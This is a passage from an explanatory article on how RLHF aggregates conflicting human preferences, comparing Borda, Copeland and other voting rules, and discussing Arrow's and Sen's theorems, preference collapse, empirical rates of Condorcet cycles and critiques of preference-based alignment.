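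Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, without human labels. When 1,000 simulated people had random preferences among ten colours, DPO won 86% of comparisons with the original model and the proportional method won 62%. The lowest ratio was zero for DPO and 0.09 for the proportional method.

The trade-off was much smaller on 52,000 general prompts, where GPT-4.1 simulated groups of raters who preferred different levels of expertise or different styles. The two methods' win rates differed by at most one percentage point. The proportional method raised the lowest ratio from 0.38 to 0.50 for style, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 for expertise. Kim and colleagues attribute the weaker pattern largely to errors by GPT-4.1, which also sorted the responses by group.

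### How well ensembles reproduce split votes

In their paper on calibrated ensembles, Halpern and colleagues tested whether several reward models together could match the share of raters who preferred each response. They trained up to eight models based on Llama-3-8B for each of four datasets with several raters per pair. The table's last column gives the number of pairs per prompt.

| Dataset | Raters | Pairs | Raters per pair | Average size of the majority | Pairs per prompt |
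|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | People | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% | 1.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 1.9 |
| Reddit TL;DR | People | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | 2.0 |
| PersonalLLM | Reward models | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | 25.3 |

On prompts held out from training, ensembles of two to four models had a lower squared error than the best possible single model that always picks the response the majority prefers. The improvement levelled off at about six models. The models weren't copies of one another, since their rankings of 100 responses to the same prompt differed noticeably.

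The comparison is less demanding than it sounds. If a share p of raters is in the majority, a model that always predicts the majority's choice has a squared error of (1 − p)², while a constant prediction of 50–50 has an error of (p − 1/2)². The first error minus the second is 3/4 − p, so the constant prediction has the lower average error on any dataset where the average majority is below 75%, as it is in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Two reward models with opposite rankings and equal weights would make that same prediction. The result on Reddit TL;DR is more impressive, because majorities there are large and a 50–50 prediction would do badly.

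These tests show that a few models can represent split votes on real data. They don't compare the responses a chatbot would give under Borda, Copeland and the ensemble.

### Simulated voters

An and colleagues tested their Soft Copeland and Soft Kemeny losses only on simulated preferences. They simulated four kinds of population, with ordinary utilities, sharply separated utilities, near-ties or a cycle. They measured how often each loss found the Copeland winner and how far its ranking was from the Kemeny ranking.

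In simulations like these, researchers know the population's true win rates, so they can check whether training produces the result that a voting rule gives. Human data with a few labels per pair rarely allows this. But the researchers also choose how often cycles and near-ties occur, so the results can't show how often a developer would encounter them.

Simulations can also reveal problems with training. An and colleagues report that the ranking learned with the Bradley-Terry loss stayed far from Kemeny's in all four populations, which is surprising for the two without cycles or near-ties. If all the win rates come from one list of utilities, the Borda and Kemeny rankings are the same, so a well-trained Bradley-Terry model should match both. For those two populations, sampling noise or incomplete training seems a more likely explanation for the gap than the voting rule.

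### How often cycles appear

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how often Condorcet cycles occur, but for images rather than text. Two panels of five professional designers compared four AI-generated designs for each prompt. The researchers used nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts per criterion. Each designer's own choices were consistent, so any cycle came from combining the designers' votes.

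For comparison, Zhu and colleagues repeatedly drew four items and five raters from three older datasets. They also calculated how often cycles would arise if five raters ranked four items at random.

| Data | Share of cases with a cycle |
|---|---|
| AI-generated images (HPSv2, four best image models) | 6.0% |
| Types of sushi | 10.7% |
| Graphic designs, all nine criteria combined | 11.7% |
| Films (MovieLens) | 14.6% |
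| Random rankings | **21.1%** |

For individual design criteria, the rate of cycles ranged from about 6% to 15%, which is high enough to matter but well below what random rankings would produce. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that random rankings make a cycle almost certain when the list of responses is long, but these lists had only four items.

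Some of the measured cycles probably arose by chance because the panels were small. The designers split three to two on 47% of pairs, and if 60% of a population prefers one design, the majority of a random panel of five will prefer it only 68% of the time. There can also be a Condorcet winner despite a cycle, which happens in about a third of the cases with a cycle when rankings are random.

Zhu and colleagues conclude from the low rates that the designers shared a weak common ranking and were not divided into factions. But the rates don't rule out factions, because if everyone belongs to one of two groups with fixed rankings, the larger group's preference wins every contest and there is never a cycle. The running example is such a population, and Borda and Copeland still disagree about it.

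### The missing measurement

No one seems to have published rates of Condorcet cycles, or of disagreement between Borda and Copeland, for PRISM or Community Alignment, the two best-known datasets on differences in what people want from chatbots. In PRISM, people wrote their own prompts and rated the replies, so different people rarely judged the same responses. In Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues released with their five-country survey, people chose their favourite of four responses, which doesn't reveal how they would rank the other three.

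To measure how often the rules disagree, researchers need several raters for each pair of responses and labels for most of the pairs under each prompt. The three human datasets in the ensemble experiments have several raters per pair but average about two pairs per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. Four responses form six pairs, so collecting about 100 labels per pair, roughly enough to confirm a 60–40 majority, would take 600 labels for a single prompt. Asking 100 people to rank all four responses would provide the same number of comparisons and also show which ones came from the same person.

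The DeepMind elections contain complete rankings, so anyone could calculate how often Borda and Copeland pick different statements. But each election has five people, so the result would partly depend on who happened to take part.

If a very large population ranks three responses at random, every contest is almost tied, and about 9% of profiles contain a cycle. In another 9%, there is a Condorcet winner but Borda picks a different response. Counting only cycles would therefore miss about half of the cases in which a majority prefers another response to Borda's choice. Real preferences are usually less evenly balanced, which should make both problems rarer, but groups with opposing priorities could make Borda miss the Condorcet winner more often.

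### Copeland in deployed models

There doesn't appear to be any public evidence that a developer has trained a deployed language model with an explicit Copeland rule. However, Halpern and colleagues report in their survey that many prominent deployments reduce split votes to majority labels and treat the lost detail as noise, which amounts to using Copeland, whether or not the developers intended it. The paper on calibrated ensembles similarly reports that several high-profile deployments trained only on binary labels.

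But binary labels produce Copeland only where several people judged each pair. With one label per pair, training tends towards Borda, as the section on majority contests explained. A company that collected several labels for some pairs and one for others could therefore use both rules without choosing either. Outsiders could tell which rule applied if developers published how many people judged each pair and how they handled split votes.

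## What a voting guarantee covers and what it leaves out

Every voting rule fails some reasonable axiom, though supporters of a rule usually cite the ones it satisfies. The axioms describe how a rule ranks responses, which is only one step in producing a language model.

### Arrow's theorem

The best-known limit on voting rules is Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which Maskin tries to answer in his defence of Borda. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014, revised December 2025) gives five conditions that no method can satisfy together when there are more than two options. The section on Borda introduced four of them: the method must accept every set of rankings (*unrestricted domain*), respect unanimous preferences (*weak Pareto*), have no dictator (*non-dictatorship*) and order any two options only by how people rank those two (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*).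 The fifth, *social ordering*, requires the result always to be a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.

A version with slightly stronger conditions has a short proof. If the method must treat all people alike, which rules out dictators, and all options alike, then all three options must tie in the evenly balanced Condorcet cycle, as the section on Borda explained. Two thirds of people prefer A to B in that cycle, so by independence every two-thirds majority must produce a tie.

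Now suppose one third of the population ranks the options A > B > C, another third A > C > B, and the last third B > A > C. Two thirds prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C, so A ties with B and B ties with C. In a ranking, A must then tie with C. But everyone prefers A to C, so weak Pareto ranks A above C, a contradiction.

A reward model gives each response a number, and numbers always form a ranking. Any reward-based method that accepts all preferences, respects unanimity and has no dictator must therefore violate independence. Borda and Copeland both do. Holding a majority vote on each pair of responses satisfies independence, but it fails social ordering because it can produce cycles. Copeland uses the same pairwise votes but ranks responses by their number of wins, including wins against third options, so the order of two responses can depend on the other responses.

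Copeland can break independence only when the majorities contain a cycle or a tie. Otherwise, its order is the majority order, so third options make no difference. Borda can break independence even without a cycle or a tie. It does so in the running example when group 2 moves C to last place, although B is the Condorcet winner both before and after the change.

### Why the theorem does not make all rules equally bad

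The common reply is that independence is too strong and a sensible method should give it up, which Conitzer and colleagues describe as the general lesson of the research that followed Arrow. The alternatives are worse. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Allan Gibbard relaxed social ordering instead, so that A could tie with B, and B with C, while A still beat C. He found that the only methods left give each member of some group a veto. If the group includes everyone, the method can rank one response above another only when nobody objects. In the running example, it would put A above C and leave the other two pairs tied.

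Arrow illustrated independence with a candidate who dies after the poll, whose ranking shouldn't affect the choice among the survivors. According to the encyclopedia, this example doesn't seem to illustrate the condition. The death changes the list of available options but nobody's preferences, whereas the condition compares two sets of preferences over the same list. Maskin objects more directly that independence excludes evidence of preference strength. Arrow thought it made no sense to compare the strength of different people's preferences, so someone who agrees with him has less reason to give up the condition.

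Arrow's theorem proves that each method fails for some set of preferences, but not how often or how badly, so some rules can still be better than others even for someone who accepts all five conditions. A developer who used one labeller's rankings and ignored everyone else's would break only non-dictatorship, and Borda also breaks only one condition, so counting broken conditions doesn't show which rule is better. Dai and Fleisig, in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, warn against concluding from the theorem that public input is unworkable, since which axioms matter depends on the decision.

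### From reward to behaviour

All these conditions apply to a ranking, but users see the language model's output. As the first section explained, RLHF ideally reweights the starting model by the exponential of the reward:

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where π₀ is the starting model, λ is the penalty weight and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. The table applies the formula to the standard fit's rewards in the running example, with a starting model that produces all three replies equally often.

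| Penalty weight λ | A | B | C | Chance that two conversations get different replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 73% | 26% | 0.4% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.05 | **99.8%** | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 0.4% |

The rewards rank the replies A, B, C in every case, so a model that varies its answers satisfies exactly the same axioms about the ranking as one that almost always gives the same answer.

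A language model can also violate an axiom that its reward model satisfies. Everyone prefers A to C, and the reward model gives A a higher reward. But suppose the starting model produces C 1,000 times as often as A. With λ = 1, training multiplies the odds of A over C by only 4.7, so C is still more than 200 times as common. With λ = 0.1, A becomes about 5,000 times as common as C, but this setting also magnifies A's small lead over B, as the table shows. Halpern and colleagues note more generally that a reward model with good properties need not produce a language model that has them.

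*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, a Bradley-Terry model gives that response a reward only 0.04 higher. A language model that starts out producing both equally often will then produce the preferred one 60% of the time with a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, 98% of the time with λ = 0.01, and every time with no penalty.

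A perfect reward model doesn't solve this problem, because the starting model also affects the result. With λ = 1 and an even start, the output matches the 51–49 split. If the starting model produces the majority's choice only 10% of the time, however, the trained model still produces it only about 10% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore replace the penalty with a bonus for variety, so that training maximises the average of

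r(y) − log π(y).

The best policy then achieves the preference matching described in the section on lotteries, whatever the starting model. The bonus applies only to responses that resemble natural language, since it would otherwise reward gibberish too. In experiments, the gap between the model's output and the reward model's preferences shrank by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

That measure assumes the reward model is correct. In the running example, where no single set of scores fits the win rates, the method's target would be the second row of the table. C would appear 11% of the time, although nobody ranks it first.

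### Errors outside the axioms

Training favors responses with high rewards, including those that the reward model overrates. Suppose one in 100,000 of the starting model's responses contains an impressive but invented citation. The reward model scores these responses 2 points too high and gives all other responses the same score. With λ = 1, responses with invented citations remain very rare. With λ = 0.1, training multiplies their odds by e^20, or about 485 million, so they make up more than 99.9% of the output.

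The reward model could rank nearly every pair in its data correctly and still have this flaw, because a dataset of 100,000 comparisons drawn from the starting model would contain about two such responses. Axioms such as Pareto optimality describe how a rule treats the preferences it is given, and they don't limit errors about responses that people haven't judged.

Voting guarantees also don't cover whether the raters could judge the responses. If 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious correct one, the wrong answer wins under Borda, Copeland and the maximal lottery. Adding raters makes that outcome more likely. With 101 independent raters, each 60% likely to prefer the wrong answer, the majority picks it about 98% of the time. Conitzer and colleagues expect input from diverse people to make feedback on factual questions more accurate, because someone is more likely to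 notice what others miss. That is plausible when raters are right more often than not, but no voting rule can guarantee that they are.

Dai and Fleisig list biases towards long answers and answers that flatter the rater. They suggest modelling labels as if each feature of a response had a hidden weight. For example, someone may like both longer answers and answers without gender stereotypes, but care much more about avoiding stereotypes than their labels suggest. A developer could then look for a reward model that does reasonably well under any plausible set of weights. More generally, Conitzer and colleagues warn that a developer could use "corrections" to people's answers to remove inconvenient feedback.

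### Who votes, and on what

The choice of raters can matter more than the choice of rule. In the running example, Copeland picks B once group 1 supplies more than half of the raters, and Borda does so once the group supplies more than two thirds, so the rules disagree only between those two thresholds. Both rules pick A if the developer hires 45% of its raters from group 1, and both pick B if it hires 70%.

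Conitzer and colleagues say that everyone an AI system affects should ideally have a say. In practice, developers have recruited raters through services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. They suggest alternatives such as elected representatives, delegated votes, and random samples like those used for citizens' assemblies. Somebody would have to speak for small children and animals. They also question whether all votes should count equally, as voting theorists usually insist. A developer might reasonably give more weight to experienced raters, or less to raters who influence one another.

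The prompts act as an agenda, so whoever selects them has some control over the result. Suppose 60% of people prefer secular replies to questions about grief, but only 30% prefer secular wedding speeches. If the reward model has just one score for religious content, the mix of prompts determines whether that score is positive or negative. Once more than two thirds of the comparisons concern grief, the model also scores secular wedding speeches higher, although 70% of people prefer religious ones.

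*Representative Social Choice* (2024), by Tianyi Qiu at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, treats the data as a sample of person-issue pairs. Qiu proves results about how well a collective choice based on the sample carries over to people and issues outside it. Some impossibility theorems similar to Arrow's still apply in this setting, so better sampling doesn't remove the need to choose between axioms.

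### Matters to keep off the ballot

Even with a perfect sample, the majority may be the wrong group to decide a question. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) gives the example of asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. Most say yes, which is good evidence that they would enjoy it but not that the model should do it. A developer might give copyright holders a veto. Similarly, if most raters don't notice some form of discrimination, a model trained on their judgments of harm will probably reproduce it. The developer could instead rely on the people most affected by the harm, who also tend to know more about it.

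The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that protecting personal choices can conflict even with following unanimous preferences. Suppose a chatbot can include irreverent jokes about religion in its replies to a devout user, to a secular user or to neither. The devout user would most like neither of them to get the jokes, but would rather get them than have the secular user enjoy them. The secular user would most like the devout user to get them, and would least like neither of them to get them.

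If each user controls their own replies, "neither" must beat "devout user", and "secular user" must beat "neither". But both users prefer "devout user" to "secular user", so the ranking forms a cycle. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Sen's theorem to RLHF. Under this theorem, a method that accepts any preferences and respects unanimity can protect the personal choices of at most one person.

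The conflict arises because each user has preferences about the other's replies. A developer can avoid it by letting users control their own settings and holding votes only on behaviour that affects others. This means overriding some unanimous preferences, which seems reasonable here. Pareto optimality is therefore not always worth requiring, even though it looks like a modest condition.

### Social choice as a guide

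Conitzer and colleagues see these difficulties as reasons to use social choice theory. Developers who collect conflicting feedback already have to decide whom to ask and how to combine the answers, and ad hoc decisions can leave out whole groups. The researchers expect an explicit process to be fairer and win broader support.

Two proposals make the voting rule explicit. In the first, several people rank the responses to each prompt, a chosen rule combines their rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. In the second, a model learns how a person's characteristics affect their ratings. The developer then simulates ratings from a representative sample of the people affected and combines those. The voters in the second method need not be the people hired to rate responses, so a developer who hired too few people from group 2 could still give that group 40% of the votes. But the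 simulated ratings are predictions, and errors in them can overturn a majority.

Dai and Fleisig agree that the theory is useful but find four mismatches with RLHF:

| | Election | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed, finite list | Samples from an infinite set of prompts and responses |
| Votes | Usually a full ranking from each voter | A few comparisons from each rater, who may not be representative |
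| Goal | One or more winners | A score for any response, including new ones |
| Test | Axioms, or the welfare of the voters | Performance on unseen prompts and responses |

They therefore rewrite the axioms. Under their version of unanimity, if everyone in the population prefers one response to another by more than some margin ε, the reward model must score the preferred response higher by more than ε, even if that response is new. This version is closer to what a developer needs, but much harder to check.

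Their version of Condorcet consistency compares responses by the average utility gap across the population instead of by the share of people who prefer each one. In the population from the welfare section where A averages 0.94 and B averages 0.60, a rule that satisfies this version must rank A first, even though 60% of people prefer B. A developer who reads that a method is "Condorcet consistent" therefore needs to check which definition the claim uses.

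Dai and Fleisig also doubt that axioms about a single winner apply to RLHF, because a reward model scores many responses. Their objection holds for the reward model, but a strongly optimised language model gives nearly everyone the same reply to a given prompt. That reply is in effect the single winner, so it is fair to ask whether most people would have preferred another.

### Are preferences the right foundation?

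A more basic objection is that a developer shouldn't be aggregating preferences at all. The theoretical case for doing so comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose each person and the AI system all maximise expected utility, they share the same beliefs, and the system prefers any gamble that everyone prefers. Harsanyi's theorem then says that the system's utility must be a weighted sum,

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

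The theorem doesn't set the weights, and it requires utilities that ordinary comparisons don't provide, so it supports neither Borda nor Copeland directly.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that preferences are the final target of alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are evidence of what matters. People may also find two options impossible to compare, in which case no utility function can represent their preferences. RLHF labellers often judge whether a response is helpful or harmless rather than say what they personally want.

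One alternative proposal is to align each AI system with standards for its role, negotiated by the people it affects. For instance, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should serve its user without harming others. The negotiators would have to agree only on these standards, not on a ranking of every possible outcome.

People may not agree on which standards AI systems should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that developers can use standards people would accept if they negotiated, and that groups can run separate systems where these do little harm to others. Where the harm is serious, they hope everyone will at least accept minimum safety standards. They also argue that weighing everyone's preferences against each other would cause even more disagreement.

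Defenders of voting can reply that negotiation doesn't remove the need to combine preferences. Halpern and colleagues point out that a written constitution for an AI system is itself made by combining people's views, and someone still has to decide what to do when its principles conflict. Someone also has to predict what people would accept in a hypothetical agreement, and those people may dispute the prediction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include social choice among the tools they would need, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. Their objection does show that a developer should know what question the raters answered before counting the answers.

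### Conflict within one person

Nearly all the theory so far assumes that each person can rank the responses, or at least has one utility for each. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) studies people who hold several priorities that may conflict. Someone asked whether a runaway trolley should spare their mother or 1,000 strangers may have strong reasons on both sides and no way to decide between them. The same person may be unable to choose between sparing an old sandwich and a plastic bag because neither matters. If they are forced to choose in both cases, their answers don't show that they were torn in the first and indifferent in the second.

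Some priorities also concern a system's behaviour as a whole. Suppose someone wants a chatbot to take its examples of political scandals equally from two parties. When shown one example from each, they have no reason to prefer either, so they pick at random and the two get nearly equal rewards. Strong optimisation can then turn a small random difference in reward into a model that always takes its examples from the same party. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases cannot reveal the most extreme priorities of this kind, even if the researcher knows they might exist.

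Borda and Copeland can partly account for indecision by counting a tie as half a vote for each side, but this treats someone who is torn the same as someone who doesn't care. In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that forcing undecided people to choose caused large errors on some measures and modest ones on others. Letting them report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even when the reports didn't show whether they were torn or didn't care.

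Flanigan and Si suggest keeping pairwise comparisons but also asking people directly about their priorities and using the answers to interpret their comparisons. Their examples mostly involve simpler decisions than writing a chatbot reply, so it is still unclear how well this would work for language models. Adding a "can't decide" button to the labelling screen would be a much smaller change, and a developer could make it without first choosing a voting rule.
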